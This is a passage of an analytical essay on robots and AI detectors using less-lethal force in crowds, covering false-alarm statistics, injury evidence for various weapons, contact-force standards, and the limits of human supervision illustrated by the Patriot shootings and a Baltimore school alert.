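For 90 percent of its alarms to be right, the machine can average only 0.11 false alarms per crowd. With 49,999 harmless people in each crowd, that is a false alarm rate of about 1 in 450,000, roughly 450 times lower than before. The example also favors the machine by assuming that an attacker is present. If only one match in a thousand has an attacker, the original machine will produce some 50,000 false alarms for every true one.

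It would also take an enormous test to show that a machine is this good. If its true false alarm rate is *p*, the chance that *n* harmless people pass without an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. So to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 450,000, roughly 1.4 million harmless people have to pass without a false alarm. If there is one false alarm, the test needs more than 2 million people.

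Those people must be independent of one another, which is hard to arrange. A full stadium of season-ticket holders would make 1.4 million visits in 28 matches, but they would be largely the same people with the same coats and bags. Testers would learn very little about the next man from a million frames of one man. They would need different places, seasons, clothes and crowds.

### Who gets the false alarms

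An average can also hide a large difference between groups. Suppose a tenth of the stadium's spectators belong to a group with a false alarm rate of 0.5 percent, while everyone else has a rate of about 0.055 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, or about 50 false alarms, but half of them involve the 5,000 people in the smaller group. Each person in that group is about nine times as likely as anyone else to face a robot by mistake.

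There is little published evidence on whether threat recognition has gaps like this. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) presents a test of vision-language models for bias by gender, race, age and skin tone, but bias on this test wouldn't translate directly into a false alarm rate for weapons. Mustafa and Husain point to known disparities in face analysis and speech recognition. They didn't break down their own results by group because they would have had to guess people's race or age from the footage, and they warn that this leaves unequal effects unmeasured.

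WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that Maryland's Inspector General for Education found no racial bias in the Baltimore County alarm. Investigating one false alarm can show what triggered it, but it takes thousands of false alarms to show whether some people are wrongly flagged more often than others. In a staged test, volunteers could state their own age and ethnicity, so nobody would have to guess.

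### After the first shot

Supporters can reply that the machine could be switched on only after gunshots, when the base rate is far higher than in a calm crowd.

The example already assumed that an attacker was present. Gunshots make that assumption reasonable, but if the machine still searches all 50,000 people, the share of alarms that are right stays at 2 percent. Knowing where the shots came from helps more. If microphones or witnesses narrowed the search to 100 people, one of them the shooter, about 91 percent of the same machine's alarms would be right.

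| Situation | True alarms, on average | False alarms, on average | Alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search of all 50,000 people | 0.99 | 50 | 2% |
| Search of 100 people near the shots | 0.99 | 0.10 | 91% |
| The same, but half of such bangs are fireworks | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 100 people, real shots, false alarm rate of 2% | 0.99 | 1.98 | 33% |
| The same, with detection down to 50% | 0.50 | 1.98 | 20% |

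The last two rows matter because a machine would make more errors after a shooting starts than in calm conditions. People run, fall on top of each other and clutch phones and bags. An off-duty officer may draw a pistol, and the machine would then correctly detect the gun but mistake the officer for the attacker. The 2 percent and 50 percent in those rows are illustrative figures that nobody has measured, but they show that most of the benefit disappears if panic raises the false alarm rate twentyfold.

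The trigger can fail as well. At its looser setting, the sound software that Mokhtari and colleagues tested detected 95 percent of the shooting segments, but it also reported violent sounds in 41 percent of the segments where the annotators hadn't relied on sound.

So the reply works for a gunman in a school corridor, where the alarm is real and few people are in view. It is weaker for a knife attack, which makes no distinctive noise for a microphone to pick up, though a witness could press a panic button instead. It doesn't apply to a robot that patrols a station all day looking for trouble.

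### Scanners and cameras in daily use

Detecting weapons should be easier for the walk-through scanners made by Evolv, an American company, than for a robot in a crowd, because people pass through the scanners in an orderly way. New York's police tried them in the subway in 2024. In 30 days they made 2,749 scans at 20 stations and had 118 false alarms, a rate of 4.29 percent, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The police found no guns but recovered 12 knives, City Limits reports. If the scanners caught all 12, about 9 percent of their alarms were right, and carrying a knife does not mean that someone will attack. At the same false-alarm rate, scanning a crowd of 50,000 would give more than 2,100 false alarms.

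The false alarm rate was higher elsewhere in the city. At a Bronx hospital in 2022, 194,000 scans produced 50,000 alarms, 85 percent of them false, according to TipRanks' *Evolv's AI gun detectors frequently report false positives, Verge reports*. False alarms therefore occurred on 22 percent of scans, and police officers set off most of the true alarms. *Stand By Me*, by the privacy group S.T.O.P. and the security-industry publication IPVM, draws on observations of the scanners at museums, a stadium and other New York venues. The scanners flagged one in four visitors, and none of those flagged had a weapon. The rate could reach 54 percent on rainy days. S.T.O.P. campaigns against surveillance, but its numbers are similar to the hospital's.

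The newest figures come from Evolv itself, which reports that its scanners at Byrnes High School in South Carolina cleared 90.7 percent of people arriving in the morning, leaving about 9 in 100 to check. Between October 2025 and March 2026, a separate bag scanner raised alerts on 1.5 percent of some 336,000 bags, or about 5,000. These rates include true alarms, but few schools find a gun every day, so harmless items probably set off most of the alerts.

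Making a scanner less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more weapons through. IPVM reports that in an earlier test, Evolv's scanner detected only 92 percent of very small pistols. Evolv had paid for that test and edited the report, according to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, so the report was unlikely to make the product look bad.

Gun-detection cameras are closer to what a robot would use. Omnilert's software runs on more than 7,000 school cameras in Baltimore County, and the company's staff check what it flags before they alert the schools. Maryland's inspector general found that the staff filtered out 96 percent of the flagged objects, Matthews reports. Of the alerts that went on to the schools, fewer than 1 percent required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to about 400 alerts and fewer than four calls.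 Some of the other alerts were for replica guns or things that deserved a second look, so the software wasn't wrong every time. But a machine that used force on everything it flagged would have been right less than once in 2,500 times.

Cameras also miss guns. Omnilert's system didn't detect a student's pistol before the shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025. Investigators blamed the camera's position, and similar systems across the district had detected at least six guns by March 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*. Unlike a wall-mounted camera, a mobile robot could move to get a better view.

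Philadelphia's transit agency sent armed plainclothes officers past 40 cameras running gun-detection software from the company ZeroEyes, and the software detected none of the guns. KYW Newsradio's *SEPTA ends pilot program that used artificial intelligence to detect guns* reports that ZeroEyes blamed old analog cameras, though half of the 40 were digital. The test was fair only if the officers' guns were in view, since a camera can't see through a jacket. ZeroEyes didn't answer when The Trace (2024) asked about its success rate.

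Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was helping to train another sensor, a weapons detector called Wi-AI, but disabled it after it kept mistaking everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

### How well police officers do it

Officers also pick the wrong person, sometimes with much more time than a robot would have. In July 2005, London police were looking for a man who had tried to blow up an Underground train the day before. They watched a block of flats linked to the suspect, followed Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician who lived there, onto a bus and into Stockwell station, and shot him dead on a train. They never lost him for long, but they were following the wrong man because they had failed to identify him at the start.

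It is hard to say how often this happens, because there doesn't seem to be a false alarm rate for officers to compare with the machine's. The two annotators in Mokhtari and colleagues' video study did very well, giving the same answer on 29 of the 30 clips they shared. But they could replay each clip and typically took about two minutes over it, while an officer on the platform is afraid and has a few seconds. One of the annotators was also an author of the paper.

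Officers watching a calm crowd must be raising far fewer false alarms than one per thousand people, since they don't draw weapons on fifty people at every match with 50,000 spectators. They suspect almost nobody, so they also miss most hidden weapons. A machine set to raise as few false alarms might miss just as many. A fair comparison therefore has to include both detection rates and false alarms, because the first alone would unfairly favor the machine and the second the officers.

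Researchers could test Sinclair's assumption that software can match a patrol officer by putting officers and machines through the same staged encounters, with crowds, phones, toy guns and people who give up halfway through, and counting both kinds of error. Some people might still not accept a machine that did better than the officers. Sparrow says "we might well expect more of robots" than the standard human soldiers meet.

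## What the force does to people nearby

Even if the robot gets all five tasks right and picks out the man with the knife on the crowded platform, the people standing next to him can still get hurt. How badly they are hurt depends on how precisely the robot delivers its force, what happens when it misses, and whether anyone can stop the force once it has started.

| Force | How precise it is | When it misses | Can it be stopped? |
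| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single impact projectile | One person, within a certain range | Hits a bystander, or the target's head instead of his legs | No |
| Scattershot | Spreads out in a cone | Part of the shot goes astray even with good aim | No |
| Gas or spray | A whole area (a gel is narrower) | People downwind breathe it in | No |
| Electric shock | One person, a few metres away | A stray dart can injure an eye | The current can, the fall can't |
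| Net | One person with clear space around him | Tangles or trips a neighbour | Only when somebody removes the net |
| Ramming | One person, if the steering is good | Hits a neighbour or a wall at full speed | Until the last instant |
| Restraint | Whoever is in the grip | Grips or pins the wrong person | Yes, if the machine notices that it should let go |

Police usually rank weapons by what they do to the target. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities* (Nielsen, Munkholm and colleagues, 2025) describes a scale that puts shock weapons, irritants, dogs and impact projectiles on one level, between physical force and lethal force. But the number of people these weapons affect differs greatly. On a railway platform, a Taser normally shocks one person, while a tear gas canister may affect two hundred.

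### Impact projectiles

Police fire rubber bullets, sponge rounds and beanbags to cause pain without piercing the skin. The emergency doctor Rohini Haar (2017) and four colleagues searched 3,228 articles about such weapons and found 26 with usable injury data. Those 26 articles covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. About 84 percent of eye injuries ended in blindness, while only about 1 percent of injuries to the arms and legs led to lasting disability.

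The 3 percent death rate comes from cases reported in medical journals, which rarely include people who go home with a bruise, so it isn't the death rate for everyone these weapons hit. One Israeli study, which included only people who had died, contributed 17 of the 53 deaths, and a study about eye surgery contributed 154 of the 300 disabilities. Haar accepts that the data can't show how common such injuries are. Projectiles containing metal caused 237 of the disabilities, so a police force that fires only sponge rounds should probably expect less lasting harm.

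*Injury patterns of less lethal kinetic impact projectiles used by law enforcement* (Beatty, Stopyra and colleagues, 2020) started from police use of force instead. It found 33 uses of impact projectiles at 11 American sites between 2005 and 2013. In 32 of these the person had mild injuries or none, and in the other the person needed hospital treatment. Nobody died. This is reassuring, but the sample is so small that, by the rule of three, zero severe injuries is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent. The study also rated injuries to the people officers were trying to arrest, so it provides little evidence about the risk to anyone standing behind them.

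In several of the studies that Haar reviewed, projectiles hit bystanders or peaceful demonstrators instead of the person the shooter had aimed at. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Head injuries, at least, were not isolated events at American protests in 2020. Kell (2020) describes a search, led by Haar, of public reports and videos from the two months after George Floyd's death, which found at least 115 people with projectile injuries to the head or neck. *Kinetic Projectile Injuries Treated During Civil Protests in Los Angeles* (Pearl, Torbati and Geiderman, 2021) describes 14 patients whom a single hospital treated for projectile injuries within 48 hours.

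A projectile is most dangerous just after it leaves the barrel, so manufacturers set a minimum range, but accuracy gets worse as the range increases. *Lethal in Disguise 2* (2022), a review by the civil-liberties network INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, gives sponge rounds a minimum range of 10 to 15 metres and a maximum effective range of 50 metres. At 50 metres, an aiming error of one degree moves the point of impact by 87 centimetres, enough for a shot aimed at the thigh to hit the face or somebody standing beside the target. If the round averages 80 metres a second, it takes about 0.6 seconds to travel that far, and somebody walking across the line of fire moves almost a metre in that time.

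A machine could aim and judge distance better than an officer. Newer projectiles can be precise enough to hit the lower third of the body at their intended range, according to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, but stress makes shooters much less accurate, and they often misjudge the distance. Stress doesn't affect a turret with a rangefinder, which could be programmed not to fire at anyone closer than 15 metres. But it still can't stop a round it has already fired if a child runs out from behind the target.

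Better aim helps much less with scattershot, which fires many pellets or rubber pieces at once. These spread out with distance, so some will miss the target however well the launcher is aimed. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* describes a long, ongoing series of eye injuries from rubber scattershot in that country. It also reports that multiple projectiles cause most eye injuries from impact weapons generally.

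### Irritants and crowd crushes

Tear gas and pepper spray cause many injuries, mostly minor ones. Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017) reviewed the medical studies in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, and *Violence Against Black Lives Matter Protestors* summarizes the totals. Among 5,131 people there were 9,261 injuries, about three quarters of them mild. Two people died and 58 were permanently disabled. These studies, too, mostly covered people whose injuries had been recorded, so the figures don't measure the risk to everyone exposed.

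Canisters caused 18 of the 58 disabilities by hitting people, including the loss of sight or a limb. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights warn that a canister fired straight at someone acts as a large, dense and often hot metal projectile. A robot could avoid this by releasing the irritant at close range. The pepper gel in the American school drones also drifts less than gas or a fine spray, but it can still splash someone beside the target.

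The worst disasters have happened when crowds tried to get away. In February 2003, security guards at the E2 nightclub in Chicago used pepper spray to break up a fight. The crowd rushed for a steep stairway, and 21 people died in the crush. In October 2022, Indonesian police fired tear gas inside the Kanjuruhan football stadium in Malang, and 135 people died, most of them as the crowd pressed towards the exits. The medical review, which counted people hurt by irritants and their canisters, recorded two deaths, far fewer than in either crush.

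The gas itself can also kill in a closed space. In 2013 Egyptian police fired tear gas into a locked van outside Abu Zaabal prison near Cairo, and 37 detainees died.

The effect of an irritant depends heavily on ventilation and exits. A robot at E2 could have sprayed exactly the right man and still started the rush for the stairs. To use spray safely, it would need information on how many people are in the room, which doors are open and where the crowd will go. It can't get any of this by observing the man more closely. The building's owner could supply some of it in advance, but doors that were open then may since have been locked.

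### Electric shocks and nets

A Taser fires two darts on thin wires, and current flows through the person only if both make contact. This makes it one of the more precise weapons for use near other people. A dart that misses can injure a bystander's eye but normally gives no shock. The operator can switch off the current, but by then the target may be falling, unable to put out his hands because his muscles are rigid. On a station platform, he could fall onto the track or onto the person next to him.

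Tasers also fail often. Thick clothing can stop a dart, and darts that land too close together affect too little muscle. APM Reports, an American public-radio newsroom, found in 2019 that the Los Angeles police rated their Tasers effective in little more than half of uses. It also found that, over three years, police fatally shot more than 250 people after a Taser had failed to stop them. Those shootings were the hardest cases, so they don't show how often Tasers fail in ordinary ones.

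A failed shock can endanger bystanders because the man still has his knife and is now in pain and probably frightened. An officer can try something else, but a robot with one pair of darts has to call for help unless its owners have given it a second weapon, perhaps one that affects a wider area.

There seem to be no published injury figures for nets fired at people. A net has to open wide enough to wrap around a person, so in a dense crowd it will probably catch somebody else. Both may fall with their arms trapped. Switching the machine off won't free them, and a frightened crowd could trample them before someone cuts the net away.

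### What the UN guidance allows

The UN human rights office's *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2020) distinguishes between weapons aimed at one person and weapons that affect a group. It says police should generally fire impact projectiles only at the legs or lower abdomen of a violent individual, and only to deal with an imminent threat of injury. It rules out metal pellets and considers weapons that fire several projectiles at once generally too inaccurate to meet the tests of necessity and proportionality.

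Tear gas is the main weapon that police may use on a group. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a major human rights treaty, set conditions for using tear gas in its General Comment No. 37, also from 2020. Police may use gas only as a last resort, after giving a spoken warning and enough time for people to leave. They shouldn't use it in confined spaces, and they must try to limit the risk of a stampede.

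Under these rules, a robot could lawfully fire a single sponge round at one violent man in a crowd, but it could almost never lawfully fire scattershot at him. A robot using gas would have to judge the whole crowd, and even perfect recognition of individuals, such as a man with a knife, would not help it do that.

The 2020 guidance also warns that firing projectiles from the air or from a height makes hits to the head more likely. This is a serious problem for armed drones, because a drone directly above a crowd is closer to people's heads than to their legs. It could fly lower to aim at the legs, but then other people's bodies would block the shot.

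The UN has been less specific about machines that act by themselves. In 2014, Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* asked the Human Rights Council to remain engaged with autonomous weapons. General Comment No. 37 went further and ruled out fully autonomous systems at assemblies if they can use lethal force without meaningful human intervention. That wording should cover impact projectiles even if a manufacturer calls them less-lethal, given the 53 deaths in Haar's review alone, but whether it covers a net or a gentle push is open to argument.

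### Machines that run into people

A one-kilogram school drone that rams an attacker at 60 miles an hour carries about 360 joules of energy. *Lethal in Disguise 2* cites a 1977 US Army study that put the threshold for probable severe damage at about 120 joules. The comparison is rough, because the army tested rubber balls about an inch wide, whereas a drone spreads its energy over a larger area and loses some by breaking. But the collision is clearly violent, and a pupil who runs into the drone's path would be hit just as hard.

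Small drones have hurt bystanders even when no one intended to use force. In December 2024, drones fell out of formation during a holiday show in Orlando, Florida, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the chest. He needed heart surgery. There seem to be no documented cases of security drones or guard robots colliding with bystanders in 2025 or 2026, though their owners may not have made every collision public. The standard example of such a collision is still from 2016, when a Knightscope robot ran over a toddler's foot.

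More recently, humanoid robots have struck people nearby. At an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, a kindergarten boy leaned in close to a Unitree G1 during a martial arts show, and the robot kicked him in the stomach. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, reports that he wasn't seriously hurt. In March, a robot of the same model had injured a child when it swung an arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi. At China's first "Robot Olympics", in 2025, a robot left its track and ran into a spectator.

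Accounts of the Xinjiang kick differ on who was in control. Lim describes such shows as programmed routines, but the parents said that staff were operating the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). Both can be true if an employee pressed a button and the robot then performed the whole kick. According to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026), engineers described the robot as working "as intended". If so, the fault was in the plan, which let a child stand within reach of a machine that didn't stop for him. The organizers could have prevented the kick with a rope barrier, but that wouldn't work for a police robot, which has to walk up to people.

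### How gently an industrial robot must touch people

Some factory robots work beside people without a fence, and engineers limit how hard these machines can press or hit. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), known as ISO/TS 15066, sets limits for each part of the body. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, the limits are conservative values for the point at which contact starts to hurt, so they are well below the point of injury.

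The specification limits force and pressure separately, since a sharp edge can cut someone with very little force. The limits are higher when a robot bumps into someone who can move away than when it traps them against a wall. On the chest, the specification allows up to 140 newtons for trapping, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, and twice that for a bump.

The limits can be turned into a speed. The specification treats the body as a spring, so the peak force *F* in a collision is

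*F* = *v* × √(*μk*)

where *v* is the speed of impact, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the masses of the robot and the person. For the chest, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and the person's effective mass is 40 kilograms. With a one-kilogram drone, *μ* comes to 0.98 kilograms. A force of 280 newtons then corresponds to a speed of about 1.8 metres a second, or 4 miles an hour. The school drones can fly 15 times as fast. The spring model isn't reliable at such speeds, but no reasonable correction would bring a 60-mile-an-hour collision within the limit.

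The kick in Xinjiang shows that these numbers can be misleading. Lim puts the force of a G1 kick at about 100 newtons. The specification allows 220 for a brief blow to an adult's abdomen, so the kick would have been within the limit. Lim's figure is probably too low for the peak force of a spinning kick. The limits also come from tests on healthy adults, and less force can hurt a small child.

The rules are still changing. According to IBF Solutions, the limits are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025, a main safety standard for industrial robots. *Cobot Safety*, a vendor's guide, reports that the values stayed the same. Work on a successor to ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification, began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*. These rules don't bind police robots, since ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots. ISO does suggest that its principles may be useful elsewhere.

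A robot with low contact force can still be unsafe. Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether even a "wimpy" robot is acceptable if it is handling a knife. A slow, padded patrol robot with a tear gas launcher raises the same problem.

### Why a robot that restrains people must exceed the limits

The substation robot pushes about as hard as a closing lift door, so it could come close to meeting the factory limits. European lift rules cap a door's closing force at 150 newtons, which is well within the limit for bumping someone's chest but slightly above the limit for trapping it. The robot would therefore have to avoid pushing anyone against the fence.

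A robot can't keep hold of a struggling adult without exceeding the pain threshold. If its grip gives way at 140 newtons, a grown man bracing his legs against the floor will break free. If it holds, his own pushing raises the pressure past the threshold, even if the robot doesn't tighten its grip. The Massachusetts bill H.5444 would avoid this problem by forbidding robots to restrain people.

Physical restraint by humans isn't safe either. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research in which civilians were injured in 40 to 50 percent of incidents where American police used force. In a 2024 investigation, the Associated Press counted more than 1,000 deaths over a decade after police had used methods that weren't supposed to kill. In many of these cases, officers had held the person face down.

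In principle, restraint is the easiest kind of force to stop, because the machine only has to let go. But a person who can't breathe twists and pushes, much like someone trying to escape. A robot that tightens its grip in response to movement could kill them. The robot could instead let go after a fixed number of seconds, as long as an officer is close enough to take over.

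## Does a human supervisor really control the machine?

An officer who takes over from a robot that is holding a man down needs to know why it grabbed him and whether he can still breathe. Every plan that relies on a human supervisor makes demands of this kind. Suppose a robot on a railway platform is about to fire a net at a man in a grey coat, and a supervisor in a control room can stop it. She controls the robot only if she has five things:

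1. Correct information. She has to see what the man is holding, and the picture has to be current.
2. Enough time to look, decide and act.
3. An understanding of the machine, including what tends to fool it and what each of her commands makes it do.
4. Authority to refuse. If she has to ask her sergeant first, or gets into trouble whenever a suspect walks away, she will rarely object.
5. A stop that works, even if the radio link is poor or somebody else has already passed the alarm on.

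A supervisor needs all five conditions to control the machine. For example, a well-trained supervisor with plenty of time can't protect the man in the grey coat if the video has frozen.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven, 2018) gives the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control, the standard that Heyns adopted, without mentioning a stop button. It starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people are responsible for what they do if their behaviour responds to reasons and is their own in the right way. Applied to machines, this theory gives two conditions for meaningful human control.

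The first condition is tracking, which requires the machine's behavior to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. If the man puts his knife down, that is a reason to stop, and a robot that fires anyway fails the condition no matter how many people are watching.

The second is tracing. It must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation. That person must be in a position to understand both what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

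Neither condition requires a person to watch the machine while it works, and full-time supervision doesn't guarantee that either is met. The substation robot that blocks a path at night could meet both with nobody in the control room, because its owners understand it and there is little it could get wrong.

Now give the supervisor on the railway platform four seconds. The robot draws a box around the man on her screen and fires unless she presses a key. If she needs a second to turn to the right screen and half a second to press the key, she has two and a half seconds left to find his hands, recognize what is in them and check who is standing behind him. If the video takes half a second to reach her and her command takes half a second to get back, she has one and a half. (Those are illustrative figures.)

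The supervisor will catch the crudest mistakes, such as the software flagging a man who is only holding an open umbrella. In harder cases she can't find a good reason to stop in time, so the robot will do much the same whether or not there is one. Her presence therefore does very little to make the robot's behavior track such reasons, and its own software would have to do the rest.

The tracing condition requires looking beyond the supervisor to whoever chose the four-second setting. A police chief who tested supervisors at that speed, and knew how many mistakes they missed, could answer for the result. If the chief copied the setting from a brochure, and the manufacturer assumed that the police would check it, perhaps nobody meets the condition. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) calls the absence of any responsible moral agent a responsibility gap, and says the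 purpose of meaningful human control is to avoid such gaps.

I think the account gets this case right, since blaming the woman at the screen would be unfair. It is less useful for writing a specification, because it leaves open how reliably a machine must respond to reasons and what happens when the people behind it have different reasons. For example, a chief may want the platform cleared quickly, while the passengers would rather wait for an officer. The outcome depends on which reasons count as "relevant", and people will disagree about that.

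### How often people follow a wrong machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

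People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. With AI advice, the chance of changing an answer was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little, and 16 percent for those who knew the most. Knowing a little about AI may make people overconfident in it.

However, the participants were bad at the task. In five practice rounds without time pressure, they averaged 2.65 right answers, while guessing would give 2.5. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has no strong reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence about untrained people than about a supervisor who can recognize a knife.

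A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first experiment. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to reveal the AI's mistakes, the study's statistical model estimates that a cadet had an 8.3 percent chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong, compared with 18.2 percent for a member of the public.

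Military training might explain the difference, but the cadets were also volunteers who took the test three years later and got 77 percent of their practice rounds right. The gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI. Nothing was at stake for either group, so a supervisor at work might be more careful or more frightened.

The experiment's design probably makes people look more independent than supervisors would be, because every participant committed to an answer before learning what the AI had concluded. The supervisor on the railway platform sees the machine's box around the man before making a judgment. The experiment also left out errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because no alarm has sounded, and it couldn't show what happens when doing nothing lets a machine go ahead.

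People also reject good advice from machines. In Kahn and colleagues' study, both cadets and members of the public rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of the trials analysed, far more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the cadets did no better than the public. Some participants may simply have trusted their first answer. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it. Training people to distrust a machine could therefore make some outcomes worse.

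### Fifty false alarms and one reviewer

The stadium example shows how good a reviewer has to be. In a crowd of 50,000 with one attacker, the machine produced about 50 false alarms and 0.99 true ones. Let a reviewer look at each alarm, reject 90 percent of the false ones and pass 95 percent of the true ones:

wrongful uses of force = 50 × 0.10 = 5

right uses of force = 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94

That leaves about five wrongful uses of force for each justified one. The reviewer has prevented 45 injuries, which is a lot, but a police force that netted five innocent spectators for every attacker would soon have to give up the machine.

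| Who checks the alarms | Wrongful uses of force | Right ones | Wrongful for each right one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 50 | 0.99 | 51 |
| One reviewer, who rejects 90% of false alarms | 5 | 0.94 | 5.3 |
| One reviewer, who rejects 96% | 2 | 0.94 | 2.1 |
| Two independent reviewers, each rejecting 90%, who must agree | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.6 |
| One reviewer, who rejects 99.8% | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.1 |

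Each reviewer passes 95 percent of the true alarms. The 90 percent rejection rate for false alarms is fair to humans, because the West Point cadets, with an 8.3 percent chance of following a wrong AI, would reject about 92 percent.

A second reviewer helps a lot only if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If an umbrella handle looks like a gun barrel to one reviewer, it may well look like one to the other. If the second reviewer catches only half of what got past the first, 2.5 wrongful uses of force remain, about three for each correct one.

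Police reviewers may do much worse than 90 percent. Researchers from the University of Essex watched six trials of live face recognition by the London police that ended in 2019. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 and judged 26 credible. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22, of whom 14 were the wrong person. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught only about half of the known false matches. At that rate, reviewers would miss about 25 of the stadium's false alarms. However, the London officers had less reason to be strict than somebody approving a net, because they could easily correct a mistake by asking the person for identification.

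London's trials fit a wider pattern. Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people can't do most of what is expected of them. Green argues that such policies can do harm, because the reassuring promise of human review lets agencies adopt flawed software and lets them and their vendors avoid blame for it. Yet Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes keeping a human in the loop as American policymakers' current default safeguard.

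The table assumes that the reviewer is always equally careful, which is doubtful. Someone who sees fifty false alarms for every real one learns that "reject" is nearly always the right answer, and may reject the real one too. If the machine is usually right, the reviewer instead gets used to approving its alarms, and may approve a false one.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units engaged eleven targets. Nine were ballistic missiles. The other two were a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died (Hawley, 2007, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist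 at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and led part of the Army's inquiry into what went wrong.

On 22 March, Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and fired. The UK government's accident summary found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The summary also attributed the accident partly to classification criteria that were much too loose for the threat from Iraq. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that several factors had contributed, including the failure of the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

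Earlier tests had shown that the Patriot system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operators' training didn't cover this. The crew lacked correct information, and what they had learned about the machine was wrong. After that training, a minute was too short for them to develop any doubt, though it was long enough to press a button.

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted to check each target before firing. They left the Patriot system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire until someone brought a launcher to ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how radar interference then produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the units should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic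 missile to hit, the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 instead.

Commanders had in effect added an approval step, and the officer gave approval without realizing it, because he had either never been told or had forgotten under pressure that "ready" meant "fire". He did have authority and a way to stop the missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand because he could still have aborted it in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, and the recommendation fits awkwardly with Heyns's point that nobody can answer for force without some control over it.

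After 35 years with the Patriot system, Hawley concludes that automation supervised by a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". People are bad at watching a screen on which almost nothing happens. Michael Vane, the general who asked for the inquiry, described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Officials could still say that Patriot met the rule requiring "positive human control", a term nobody had clearly defined, as long as somebody was sitting at the console.

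Two mistakes in eleven engagements is an alarming share, though it leaves out all the friendly aircraft that Patriot correctly ignored. Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to manage each step, and a large salvo would overwhelm any crew. Police face nothing comparable, but they also have long quiet shifts, crews trained on short courses, and equipment that is usually right.

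### A bag of chips in Baltimore County

At 7:04 p.m. on 20 October 2025, a camera at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, filmed Taki Allen, a student, sitting outside with teammates and holding a bag of Doritos. Omnilert's gun-detection software sent an alert.

Human review then worked as intended. By 7:06, two of the school system's safety officials and a police employee assigned to school safety had looked at the image and cancelled the alert, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). Under the school system's rules, only its safety department decides whether to call the police about an alert, and other staff are notified for their information.

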